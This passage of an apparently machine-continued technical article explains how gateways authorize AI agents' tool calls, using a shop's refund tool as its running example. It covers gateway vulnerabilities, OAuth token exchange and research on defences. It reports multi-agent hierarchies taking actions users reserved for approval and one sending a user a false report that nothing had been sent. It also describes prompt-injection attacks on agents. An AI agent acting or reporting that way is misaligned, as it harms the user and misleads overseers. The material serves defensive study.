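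The rule therefore has to apply again when the call arrives. In an example from Learn Cloud Native (2026), agentgateway sits in front of a public test server and allows only its `echo` tool. The `get-sum` tool disappears from the list, and a handwritten call to it must still pass the same rule before agentgateway forwards it. Even when enforced at both points, a rule about tool names doesn't limit what a permitted tool can do. Surapani and colleagues criticise systems that only shorten the list, because the remaining tools may accept harmful arguments. `issue_refund` has to stay available for the broken lamp, so the gateway must check more than the tool's name.

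### When the gateway and the backend read different requests

A gateway that agents cannot bypass can still fail if it checks something other than what the backend receives. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes three such faults, all of which agentgateway's developers have since fixed.

One weakness arises when a gateway turns a tool call into an ordinary web request by inserting the arguments into its path, query string or headers. According to an earlier disclosure, four products (Higress, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Unla) let an argument alter parts of the request beyond its own field. In the shop, an `order_id` of `../customers/88` might turn a request for an order into a request for a customer's record. Version 0.12.0 of agentgateway encodes special characters in path and query values so that they can't change the structure of the address.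 It also rejects any header that isn't declared in the backend's interface description.

Another fault involved the sessions that MCP has since dropped. Guan set up one route to a sensitive server, with a rule that denied all traffic, and another to a permissive server, with a rule that allowed all traffic. Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway let a client open a session on the sensitive route despite the rule. If the client then presented that session's identifier on the permissive route, agentgateway applied the permissive rule but sent the call over the existing connection to the sensitive server. Its developers rated the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10. The gateway now rejects a session that belongs to a different backend, and other gateways that still serve older MCP clients need the same check.

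The remaining fault affected rules that read the request body, and the shop needs such a rule for its refund limit. agentgateway's rules for MCP calls can use the tool's name but not its arguments, so a limit on the amount has to go into a general HTTP rule or a separate policy engine. With a separate engine, the operator must also configure the gateway to send it the body. Cerbos, which sells such an engine, notes that the decision otherwise depends only on the path and headers.

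Gateways limit how much of a request body they hold in memory, since a very large one could exhaust it. Before version 1.4.0, when a body exceeded the limit, agentgateway passed only the first part to its rules, without indicating that it was incomplete, and then forwarded the whole body to the backend. Guan wrote a rule to deny any request containing the text `attacker-payload`. The rule blocked a small request with that text but missed it when Guan placed it after a long padding field. If the shop's refund tool accepted a free-text note, an attacker could put a very long note before the amount, and the gateway's rule would not check the 300.

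In version 1.4.0, a rule can use the request body only if the gateway has all of it. If the body is too large, the rule can't be evaluated, and the rule's type determines whether the request goes through.

### Failing open and failing closed

A check fails open if an error lets the request through, and fails closed if an error stops it. agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* describes how errors affect three types of rule. A `deny` rule that can't be evaluated counts as not matching, so it doesn't block the request. An `allow` rule that can't be evaluated doesn't permit the request, although another `allow` rule still might. A `require` rule that can't be evaluated blocks the request.

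The documentation illustrates this with two rules that seem to say the same thing. Both are meant to admit only requests whose token names `my-service` as its audience, the service for which the token is valid:

```
- deny: 'jwt.aud != "my-service"'
- require: 'jwt.aud == "my-service"'
```

If the token names another service, both rules reject the request. If the request has no token, neither expression can be evaluated, and the `require` rule rejects the request but the `deny` rule lets it continue. A caller could therefore get past the `deny` rule by leaving the token out.

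The same problem limits the fix for oversized bodies. In version 1.4.0, a `deny` rule that searches the body no longer treats part of an oversized body as the whole. It fails instead, but the failure doesn't block the request. Guan's padding trick would therefore still work against a gateway that relied on such a rule alone. Developers have to rewrite the rule as `allow` or `require` to stop the request.

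Developers also have to decide what happens to a request that no rule mentions. agentgateway permits every request if it has no rules, and it permits any unmatched request if it has only `deny` and `require` rules. Once it has an `allow` rule, it refuses any request that no `allow` rule matches. Google Cloud also permits unmatched requests when a policy contains only denials, according to its *Authorization policy overview*. AWS's gateway policies refuse requests by default, and a rule that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it.

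This difference matters when the shop adds a tool. Suppose its developers give the assistant `change_address`, which could send a customer's parcel to a stranger. A gateway with only `deny` rules would pass calls to the new tool from the first day. A gateway with a list of permitted tools would block them until somebody wrote a rule for the tool, and the developers would notice the failed calls immediately. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer refusing by default for the same reason.

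A gateway that fails closed would also stop legitimate refunds during an outage in the shop's approval records. Yang and colleagues found that errors can push an agent toward more powerful tools, so a gateway that refuses `issue_refund` during an outage must also refuse the administrative refund tool. Developers may reasonably still allow harmless requests, such as reading the shop's public opening hours.

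### Gateways as targets

Keeping credentials in the gateway protects them from the agent, but it also collects them in one program. Flaws in LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, show how attackers can exploit this, although it is mainly a gateway to models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway* explains that such a gateway stores the keys for model providers' services and forwards an application's requests to them.

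In the shop, a model gateway would carry the customer's message to the model and bring back the proposed call to `issue_refund`. A tool gateway would receive that call when the agent program tried to run it, and would hold the payment system's credential. The model gateway could filter proposed calls out of the model's answers, but this wouldn't give complete mediation, since a program can request a refund without consulting a model. An attacker who controls the model gateway can also change the model's answers and insert tool calls, so the tool gateway has to check every call even if the model's provider is trustworthy.

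The security company Check Point published an analysis of two LiteLLM flaws on 13 October 2026. The first, CVE-2026-35029, allowed vertical escalation inside the gateway, the program that is supposed to control access. OSV's public security advisory *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) explains that the function for changing the gateway's configuration did not check whether the user was an administrator. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, even a user with read-only access could read files on the server, replace the administrators' credentials, and make the gateway download and run code.

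The second flaw, CVE-2026-59823, let any user of the gateway send its requests to a server they chose. The requests carried the API key for the model provider, so an attacker could collect the key without breaking into the provider's systems. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives severity scores of 8.7 out of 10 for the first flaw and 5.3 for the second.

Both flaws were fixed before Check Point's October analysis. Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA* reports that version 1.83.0 fixed the first and version 1.83.9, released on 17 April, fixed the second. Installing 1.83.9 is no longer enough. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377* describes another flaw, published in September, that lets logged-in users extract stored provider credentials. Versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 fix this flaw.

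Attackers had tried to exploit the first flaw well before October. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports results from honeypots, decoy systems that record attacks. The honeypots received about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administrative functions between February and June 2026, including about 1,000 to the vulnerable configuration function. Some of these were attempts to read files in the way the flaw allows. The requests show that attackers were looking for vulnerable gateways, but not how many companies lost credentials.

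LiteLLM can also connect to MCP servers, and a flaw in that feature is closer to the shop's case. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that two functions for previewing an MCP server accepted a complete configuration from the user, including the command to start the server. LiteLLM ran that command with its own privileges. The functions required a valid key but did not check the user's role, so anyone with a low-privilege key could run any command on the gateway's machine. Like Hardy's compiler, the gateway used its own authority to carry out a request the user had no right to make.

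The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed in June that attackers were exploiting this flaw, though no details of the attacks were available. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai found that a second flaw, in a web framework that LiteLLM uses, could remove the need for a key. They warned that an attacker could then steal the gateway's stored secrets and compromise connected systems.

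Check Point advises companies to review who has an account on the gateway and to test whether limited roles really restrict their users. The shop can also run its tool gateway separately from its gateway to models, so that a flaw in one doesn't immediately expose the credentials in the other. It should still plan for an attacker taking over the tool gateway. The attacker could then use the service account and skip every rule the gateway enforces. If the payment system itself requires approval for refunds above 50 euros, and the gateway can't record approvals, the attacker could issue many small refunds but no larger ones.

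## Tying each request to a user, an agent and a task

Before a gateway can apply the shop's rules, it has to identify the user, agent and task behind each request. For a call to refund 20 euros on order 1042, the gateway needs the user's identity because only the customer who placed the order may have the refund. It needs the agent's identity because the support assistant may issue refunds and the courier's agent may not, even if both are helping the same customer. It also needs a record of the task, because a refund is appropriate for a complaint about a broken lamp but not for a question about a delivery date.

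The payment system usually receives only a service account's credential, an order number and an amount. The model can't reliably identify the customer, agent or task behind the request, because planted text could change its answer. The customer's identity has to come from her login session, as in Quarkslab's fix, and the agent's identity from a credential that the model can't edit. The task is harder to establish because a login system has no record of it.

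### One refund under three credentials

The shop could send the refund to the payment system with the shared service account, with the customer's own token, or with a new token issued for this refund. Each credential would carry different information (the lifetimes are illustrative):

| Field | Service account | Customer's token, passed along | New token for this refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | None | `customer-31` | `customer-31` |
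| Agent | `support-assistant` | None | `support-assistant` |
| Valid at | Payment system and order database | The shop's MCP server | Payment system |
| Permission | Read every order, refund up to 5,000 euros | Everything the customer may do | Refund up to 20 euros on order 1042 |
| Task | None | None | Identifier of the customer's request |
| Lifetime | Months | One hour | Two minutes |

As the earlier examples showed, backends can't tell which customer the assistant is acting for when it uses the service account. If the assistant forwarded the customer's token instead, the order database could identify her and refuse her request for order 2077. But the backends could no longer distinguish her actions from the assistant's. AuthZed's *MCP authorization patterns* adds that an attacker who takes over the agent could use a forwarded token to act as the customer across connected services. The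 token also covers everything she is allowed to do, so planted instructions could still cause the assistant to misuse it, as in EchoLeak.

A new token avoids these problems by naming both parties and limiting what the agent can do. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) describes a version in which the authorization server issues a token with information about the resource, the MCP client and the MCP server, and the downstream service uses all of it to decide whether to allow the request. This requires an extra request to the authorization server and a backend that can read the token. If the payment system accepts only a fixed key, the gateway can still use the new token for its own decision, but it then has to attach the fixed key, and the payment system doesn't receive the information in the token.

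### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth has a standard way to obtain such a token. The IETF, the body that publishes many internet standards, defined token exchange in RFC 8693 in 2020. For the refund, it would work as follows:

1. The customer logs in, and the assistant calls the gateway with a token that identifies her and is valid only there.
2. The gateway checks the token and asks the authorization server to exchange it. It sends her token as the `subject_token` and a token identifying the assistant as the `actor_token`. It also names the payment system as the audience.
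3. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for this customer. Her token can contain a `may_act` field that names who is allowed to.
4. The authorization server issues a new token for the payment system. Its `sub` field identifies the customer, and its `act` field identifies the assistant.
5. The gateway attaches the new token to the refund request. The payment system checks the token's signature, audience and expiry, then applies its rules to both identities.

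The actor token is optional in RFC 8693. Without it, the authorization server may issue a token that identifies only the customer, which the standard calls impersonation. The shop needs delegation, where the token identifies both the customer and the assistant, because its rules for the two differ.

If several agents handle a request, the token can list them by nesting one `act` field inside another. Under RFC 8693, however, a service must base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current agent, and earlier agents are listed only for information. If the courier's agent passed a refund request to the assistant, the payment system couldn't refuse the request on the grounds that the courier's agent was in the list. The authorization server would have to apply that restriction before it issued the assistant's token. The standard also doesn't require each new token to grant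 less than the last one, so the shop has to configure that too.

### Writing the refund's limits into the token

A scope such as `refunds:write` can't express "up to 20 euros on order 1042". Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396 in 2023, add the `authorization_details` parameter for such limits. It holds a list of JSON objects, each with a required `type` that determines which other fields the object may contain. Developers can use the standard's common fields, including `actions` and `identifier`, and define their own.

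The shop would first define a refund type and register it with its authorization server. The gateway would then add the details to its exchange request, if the server supports both standards. The server must reject a type it doesn't recognise or an object with invalid fields. If the request is acceptable, the server decides what to grant, with the customer's consent where the shop requires it, and returns the granted details with the token. The contents of the finished token might be:

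```
{"sub": "customer-31",
 "act": {"sub": "support-assistant"},
 "aud": "payments",
 "exp": 1791374520,
 "authorization_details": [
   {"type": "shop_refund",
    "actions": ["issue"],
    "identifier": "1042",
    "max_amount": "20.00",
    "currency": "EUR"}]}
```

The payment system compares the refund with these details and refuses a larger sum or a different order. If the gateway copies the details from the model's tool call, an attacker who can change the call can also change the limits in the token. Code should therefore fill in the order number, as in the earlier menu example, and take the amount from the shop's records or from a confirmation that the customer gives outside the chat. The payment system must also record that it has paid the refund, or the assistant could reuse the token for several refunds of 20 euros before it expires.

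Neither standard has a dedicated field for the user's task. The IETF's OAuth working group has drafted a format called transaction tokens that comes closer. When a request enters a company's systems, a service issues a short-lived signed token with the user's identity, the request's context and a unique transaction identifier. Each internal service receives the token with the call. Because the token is signed, a compromised service can't simply change the user's identity. A related draft adds information about the agent. Both drafts could change or lapse before becoming standards, so developers should check their status before relying on the exact fields. The transaction identifier only shows which calls belong to the same request, so the gateway still needs a policy for what that request allows.

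### The MCP rules for tokens

MCP covers the connection from the client to the MCP server. WorkOS (2026) reports that the 28 July revision was still current in September. That revision relies on OAuth 2.1 and a format for client descriptions, both of which Model Context Protocol cites as IETF drafts.

A client that calls a protected MCP server without a token receives an error that points to a description of the server, which names the authorization server. The client then obtains an identifier, preferably a web address where the authorization server can fetch the client's description. The older method, automatic client registration, is deprecated. The client must include the MCP server's address in a `resource` parameter both when it sends the user to log in and when it collects the token, even if the authorization server ignores the parameter. Because the authorization server may ignore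 it, the MCP server must check that each token was issued for its own use.

The July revision also protects clients that use several authorization servers. Before the user logs in, the client records which server it expects to respond. If the response names a different server, the client must reject it and not forward the login code. Authorization servers should include their name in the response, and the project expects to make this mandatory.

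MCP's ban on accepting other services' tokens protects the shop's customers. If the shop's MCP server accepted tokens issued for the courier's website, the courier could use a customer's token to read her orders at the shop. MCP's ban on forwarding tokens protects the backend in the same way. If the payment system accepted tokens issued for the MCP server, it would lack the check that stops other services from reusing them.

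One server that broke the rule connected agents to Nextcloud, a file-storage product. According to Glama's *ADR-005*, a design record for the server, it passed tokens intended for itself straight to Nextcloud. The proposed fix removes every path that does this. By default, the server requires a token that names both the MCP server and Nextcloud as audiences, but operators can choose token exchange instead. *ADR-005* treats both options as compliant. However, an attacker who steals a two-audience token can use it directly at Nextcloud, whereas the token in an exchange setup works only at the MCP server until the server exchanges it.

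Other parts of an MCP request can be mistaken for proof of identity. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends in its list of changes that clients identify themselves on every request, but each client supplies its own name. A gateway can log that name but should take the agent's identity from a verified credential. Handles also don't prove identity. Because the protocol has removed sessions, a server that needs to keep state between calls now gives the client a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. If the shop's server used a handle for a half-finished refund, it would have to check that the handle belonged to the customer in the token, just as it checks an order number.

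### Servers that don't check the caller

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that many MCP servers don't tie authorization to the caller. They call this caller identity confusion. Once a legitimate user authorizes the server, it stores the result, and anyone else who can reach the server can use that authorization without stealing a credential.

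The researchers built a program, MCPAuthChecker, to look for this fault in 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It first finds the code that runs when a tool call arrives, which is difficult because developers register tools in many ways. It then traces each path from that code to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or contacting another service, and looks for an authorization check on the path. If a server contains a check that may only read a stored result, the program starts the server and sends it test calls. If a sensitive operation succeeds without an authorization failure or a new prompt, the program classifies the call as having run on the existing authorization.

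By the headline count, 2,846 servers, or 46.4 percent, were insecure. The detailed results imply a higher share. Their percentages work out to about 5,400 classified servers, of which the same 2,846 make up nearly 53 percent. The researchers distinguish three faults:

- About 1,280 servers had tools with no authorization check.
- About 240 had tools that checked once and stored the result.
- About 1,640 had tools that checked during operation but relied on stored state or applied the check inconsistently.

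These figures add up to more than 2,846, probably because some servers had more than one fault.

Popular projects were no more secure. Among servers with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, about 65 percent were insecure, though that group contained only 66 servers. Huang and colleagues give the example of a server for the messaging service Slack that logs in once with a powerful token and reuses it for every call. Anyone who can call its tools can read or post messages, and Slack can't distinguish those calls from legitimate ones.

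In a sample of 100 projects, MCPAuthChecker's authorization analysis had a recall of 92.3 percent for Python and 90.1 percent for the other two languages, with false-positive rates below 5 percent. The study doesn't show that half of all deployed servers are open to attack, because an attacker has to be able to reach the server, and some of these programs may run only on their owner's computer. The test calls show that a server reused its authorization, which is weaker evidence than a successful call from a second user's account. The results are still reason enough for the shop to test any MCP server it adopts with two customer accounts, and to have the gateway check the caller on every call.

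### Losing the user's limits between agents

Even a correctly identified customer can lose control of her request when one agent hands it to another. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MASDRIFT* with 600 simulated office tasks, none containing an attack, in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. Each task involved preparatory work and reserved other actions for the user's later approval. In one, agents had to check supplier payments and draft a batch without paying anyone, although the payment tool was available. On average, a task offered about 11 tools and reserved three actions.

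The researchers gave the tasks to single agents, to networks of two, four or eight equal agents, and to hierarchies in which one to three levels of supervisors directed the agents that used the tools. Averaged over five models, the results were:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed (%) | Tasks with an unauthorized action (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | about 85 | 0.4 |
| Equal agents | 86.1 | 0.7 |
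| Hierarchies, all types | 97.1 | 11.7 |
| One supervisor level | 93.9 | 2.7 |
| Three supervisor levels | 98.6 | 19.8 |

In one healthcare task, a user asked agents to prepare a child's immunization record for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. The chief supervisor repeated this limit correctly. The supervisor below it then passed an empty message to each of two agents, and both sent the record to the school. The user received a false final report that nothing had been sent.

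Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to handoffs like these, but their figures suggest a second cause. With Qwen3.7 Plus and three supervisor levels, agents took unauthorized actions in 33.5 percent of tasks, but the evaluation found a weakened or missing limit in only 1.3 percent. In nearly all of those failures, the limit seems to have reached the agent that broke it. The instructions may have contributed, because workers in the hierarchies were told to use all relevant tools and not to stop after a partial lookup, while the equal agents were not. The hierarchies also made many more tool calls, so they had more chances to take an unauthorized action.

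GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. It often dropped the user's limit when it led a hierarchy, but agents also running on Sol took unauthorized actions in only about 1 percent of tasks. When Sol directed agents running on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate in hierarchies rose to 24.9 percent. A company that tested only hierarchies made up entirely of Sol agents would have missed the problem. The paper reports 600 tasks for every model, but its token totals imply that the Sol-only runs covered about 200, so small differences in those results mean little.

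### Checking the original request or shrinking the permission

Xu and colleagues tested two defences. In both, a separate model first reads the user's request and the list of tools, but none of the agents' messages. It then assigns each tool a permitted scope and one of three stages: allowed now, allowed after approval, or never allowed.

When an agent makes a call, the monitor gives it two scores. The scope score ρ is 0 if the call fits the permitted scope, 1 if this is uncertain and 2 if it doesn't fit. The stage score ζ is 0, 1 or 2 for the three stages in order. The decision is the higher score:

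*decision* = max(ρ, ζ)

A result of 0 allows the call, 1 requires the user's confirmation and 2 refuses it. If a customer asks the assistant to prepare a 20-euro refund and check with her before paying, `issue_refund` has a stage score of 1. The monitor would ask her to confirm a 20-euro refund on the right order and refuse one on a different order.

The defences differ in which policy the monitor uses. The source-anchored version keeps the original policy outside the agents' conversation, and the monitor checks every call against it. In the chain version, each handoff carries a copy of the policy. A model can narrow that copy for the next agent, but ordinary code prevents the model from adding permissions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed across all the multi-agent arrangements. In the main test, the system automatically approved every confirmation request. The researchers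 then recalculated the source-anchored results as if the user had refused them all.

| Model | No defence | Original request, confirmations approved | Original request, confirmations refused | Shrinking permission |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.0 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 94.9 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 90.0 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.5 | 80.4 | 79.3 | 73.1 |
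| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.7 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 86.7 |
| Sol directing Nano | 94.2 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 57.9 |

Checking against the original request lowered the completion rate by 1.6 percentage points overall and by 4.5 at most. The shrinking permission lowered it by 5 to 36.3 points but almost eliminated unauthorized actions, with a highest rate of 0.2 percent. Checking against the original request left rates of up to 5.2 percent. Most of those remaining actions had gone through a confirmation that the system approved automatically. When every confirmation was refused, the highest rate under this check was 0.1 percent, and the completion rate was still higher than with the shrinking permission for every model.

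The shrinking permission failed because the models narrowed it too far. A supervisor has to predict which tools the agents below it will need, and the model that rewrote the permission couldn't read the user's original request. With Qwen3.7 Plus, the monitor blocked 54.5 percent of the attempted calls that the task required. This is evidence against letting a model decide which permissions to remove at each handoff, but not against using code to limit a token to order 1042, since the code removes only permissions that the refund can't need.

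The source-anchored policy, like Ji and colleagues' definition of escalation, starts from the user's request, so the gateway still has to check separately whether the customer has a right to the order she names. Xu and colleagues tested no attacks, and the model that checks a call's scope reads arguments that an attacker may have written. The shop should therefore store the policy in the gateway under the request's transaction identifier, where the assistant and the courier's agent can't edit it, and use fixed code for any check it can make against its own records.

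## Deciding on a single request and filtering the answer

Once the gateway knows the user, the agent and the task, it works out the action and the resource. In the broken lamp example, the tool name `issue_refund` identifies the action and the argument 1042 identifies the order, whose current record the gateway fetches from the shop's database. If no rule covers the action, the gateway refuses the call. If a rule covers it, the gateway compares the argument values with that rule's conditions, then permits the request, narrows it, holds it for approval or refuses it.

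Several rules may apply to the same call, so developers also must decide which one takes precedence. The safest choice is to apply the strictest result, as Xu and colleagues' monitor does. The order of the checks matters too. *Agentao* (2026) describes a program for running agents, which applies some hard safety checks before the ordinary rules. In this program, a restriction for the current task still applies even if a broad rule allows the tool.

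### A short policy for the shop

The shop's rules for reading orders and issuing refunds fit on a few lines:

```
Default: refuse

get_order(order_id)
  require  order.customer = token.user
  return   order number, items, price, delivery status

issue_refund(order_id, amount)
  require  token.agent = support-assistant
  require  order.customer = token.user
  require  amount is a finite number, above 0 and
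           no more than order.paid - order.refunded
  require  claim belongs to this order and is unpaid
  hold     if amount > 50, until an employee approves this request
  permit   otherwise
```

Here `token` is the verified credential, and `order` and `claim` are records that the gateway looks up itself. The shop's code opens a claim when a customer reports a problem with an item, and it attaches the claim's number to the conversation separately from the model's arguments. Suppose the customer paid 450 euros for order 1042 and has one unpaid claim on it. The first three requests below are separate cases, and the fourth continues the first case.

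| Request | What the gateway finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 40 euros on order 1042 | Her order, an unpaid claim and an amount below the limit | Permit |
| Refund 400 euros on order 1042 | Her order and an unpaid claim, but an amount above 50 euros | Hold |
| Read order 2077 | Another customer's order | Refuse |
| Refund 40 euros on order 1042 again | A claim that the shop has already paid | Refuse, and return the earlier result |

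The gateway should answer a request for order 2077 the same way it answers a request for an order that doesn't exist. Otherwise the customer could learn which order numbers are in use.

The repeated refund may be accidental. If the payment system pays but its response gets lost, the assistant may treat the call as failed and retry. The claim number lets the gateway recognise the repeat while still allowing two refunds of 40 euros for two broken lamps. This check works only if the model can't supply the number, because it could invent a new one for each attempt. The gateway must also check the claim and mark it as in progress in a single step, or two copies of the request that arrive together could both pass the check. A limit on her total refunds would also need a record of earlier calls.

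The gateway can narrow a request that is too broad, although none of these requests needs it. If the assistant asks for all recent orders, the gateway can add the customer's number to the query so that the database returns only her orders.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that passes the model's calls to the tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. None of them, by default, used fixed code to check a call's argument values before the tool ran and stop the call if the check failed.

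LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all control which tools the agent has. LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by the name in the model's call, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. Human approval is required only if developers add that step. LlamaIndex also checks that the tool exists and then runs it with the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit lets developers limit the kinds of action and the permissions of the payment key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies. Stripe may make further checks on its own servers, which the audit didn't cover.

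Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in these products, because they leave authorization to the developer. In a demonstration with no authorization check, real LangChain code ran a handwritten call that changed a mock shop's payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate, the checker that accompanies the audit, blocked the same call.

ScopeGate makes five checks in order:

1. Scope: the policy must list the tool.
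2. Authorization: if the policy lists the permitted values for an argument, the call must use one of them.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. Idempotency: if the policy requires it, a call that changes something must come with a key for the operation, which helps a backend recognise repeats.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate refuses every call that hasn't passed the other checks, including when a check causes an error.

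An early version of the money check rejected an amount only if it exceeded the ceiling. This let through NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because NaN isn't greater than any ceiling. The current version rejects NaN because it isn't a finite number.

ScopeGate would handle two of the shop's four requests correctly if the shop gave it a list of the customer's own orders. It would permit the 40 euros and refuse order 2077. But it can only allow or deny, so it can't hold the 400 euros for an employee. It would also let the repeated refund through, because it checks only that a key is present. The payment system would have to record which keys it had already used. According to the published pseudocode, an argument without a list of permitted values also passes unchecked. If the shop added a `payout_account` argument to the refund tool, an attacker's account would pass until somebody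 wrote a rule for that argument.

### Rules that people write and rules that models derive

Mellafe Zuvic rules out any policy that comes even indirectly from a model, because the text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the policy. People can follow this advice for rules that apply to every conversation, such as the 50-euro limit, but two recent systems rely partly on models for permissions that depend on a customer's request.

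In ActGov, a model drafts rules before the product goes live. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, give the model the tool descriptions, examples of harmless tasks and records of attacks. It writes rules about a fixed set of facts, such as whether a tool sends data outside and where an argument came from. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, then searches for a combination of facts *r* and a decision *v* that satisfy:

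∃ *r*, *v*: *Domain*(*r*) ∧ *P*(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*A*(*r*, *v*)

*Domain*(*r*) means that the combination of facts is possible, *P*(*r*, *v*) that the rules lead to this decision, and *A*(*r*, *v*) that the decision meets a safety requirement set in advance. Any solution is a case in which the rules break the requirement, so the model has to revise them. If there is no solution, administrators review the rules before ActGov uses them. In the shop, the requirement might be that refunds above 50 euros need approval. Z3 could prove that the rules always meet this requirement, but not that 50 euros is a sensible limit.

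While the agent works, fixed code applies the finished rules, but a model still supplies some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted text. If the model gets this wrong, the rules can permit an attacker's call even though Z3 found no fault in them.

The rules also depend heavily on the tasks that the drafting model has seen. Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDyn, a set of simulated open-ended tasks, some with planted instructions. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, attacks succeeded in 8.6 percent of cases without a defence and 0.7 percent with ActGov, but the agent completed fewer of the tasks that contained no attack, 60.0 percent instead of 76.7. When the rules were drafted from AgentDojo, another set of simulated tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0 percent of the tasks that contained no attack. The shop should therefore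 expect such rules to block a lot of legitimate work when it adds tools or its customers' requests change.

In a smaller test without human review, the same agent completed between 28.3 and 53.3 percent of harmless tasks, depending on which model had drafted the rules.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) derives new permissions from each request. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model uses the user's request and the developer's tool definitions to list the tools the task needs, how often the agent may use each one, and where each sensitive argument must come from. Some values must match the user's request or a trusted record, while others must come from a particular field in another tool's result. Harmless arguments are unrestricted. For a request to refund 20 euros on order 1042, the permission would cover one call to `issue_refund` with that order and amount.

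Fixed code then checks every call. The task must have reached the right stage, the tool and arguments must match the permission, and the agent must have at least one use left. ToolFence reserves a use before it runs the call. It deducts the use if the call succeeds and releases it if the call definitely had no effect. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved until the system can establish what happened. The shop could treat its refund claims the same way when a response from the payment system gets lost.

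If the first list of permissions omits a necessary step, another model can add a permission, and fixed code still checks the actual call against it. Li and colleagues tested the system with parts removed one at a time, using the Llama 3.3-70B model and attacks through tool results and stored memory. Attacks succeeded 5.1 percent of the time against the full system and 24.0 percent of the time without the checks on arguments. Removing the ability to add permissions left the attack success rate about the same but reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3 to 35.8 percent.

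A simpler design in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) also has a model list the necessary tools before the run, and it blocks all others. But it doesn't constrain arguments whose values the agent has to look up. This avoids refusing legitimate values that couldn't be known in advance, but an attacker could change them.

ToolFence's source checks also have a limit. In one AgentDojo task, the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, and ToolFence permitted payments to that account. No check of where a value came from can catch this, because the value did come from the user. The same gap remains when a user asks for a receipt to be sent to "the address in my ticket", because the ticket is a permitted source.

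Longer attacks are harder for ToolFence to stop. On AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions over several records, attacks on the Qwen3-max model succeeded 29.4 percent of the time with ToolFence and 76.3 percent without it. Li and colleagues explain that such instructions can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, so the reviewing model may add an overly broad permission.

People can also write the policy and leave a model to apply it. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a tool that changes data stays locked until a model judges that tool results confirm every condition in the written policy and that the user has consented where the policy requires it. If the model misjudges a condition, it could unlock the tool too early.

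The shop can limit the damage from such mistakes by requiring each call to satisfy both the handwritten rules and the derived permission. A faulty derived permission could then block a legitimate refund, but it couldn't allow one that the handwritten rules forbid.

### An owner's limit that agents can't raise

Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE) applies the same principle to two sets of written rules. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe it in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* as a gateway that checks both the request and the answer. They work for Redpanda, a data company that uses the design in its production system, but their test results come from a simpler public prototype.

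The owner of a data source writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do with it. Each agent can have a second policy, which can only reduce that maximum. In the shop, the two policies for listing orders might combine as follows:

| | Owner's policy | Assistant's policy | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Last two years | This customer's | This customer's from the last two years |
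| Maximum number | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Fields | Number, items, status, address | Number, items, status, email | Number, items, status |

The assistant's developers included the email field, but the assistant doesn't receive it because the owner never allowed it. Millstone and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If *T*(*S*) is the set of exchanges that the owner's policy *S* allows, and *T*(*S*, *A*) is the set that remains after adding the agent's policy *A*, then:

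*T*(*S*, *A*) ⊆ *T*(*S*)

The proof holds only if the gateway identifies the agent reliably, since an agent without a policy of its own gets everything the owner allows, and if every request and answer passes through the gateway. The result covers individual calls and doesn't limit what an agent can infer from several answers. It also can't correct an owner's policy that is too generous.

To narrow a request, the gateway adds the policy's conditions to the query before the database runs it. This is easy to get wrong. Suppose the assistant asks for orders that are late or damaged, and the gateway adds the customer's number to the end:

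```
late OR damaged AND customer = 31
```

A typical database evaluates `AND` before `OR`, so it returns every customer's late orders along with this customer's damaged ones. To prevent this, the gateway has to put brackets around the original condition. If it can't combine the conditions reliably in a backend's query language, OBPE requires it to refuse the request. The gateway enforces the maximum number again when the answer arrives, in case the backend didn't apply it.

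### Removing data from the answer

Even the customer's own order can contain data the assistant doesn't need, such as an employee's private notes. Once the model has read a note, it can repeat it in the chat or in an email. The gateway therefore has to filter the answer before passing it to the model.

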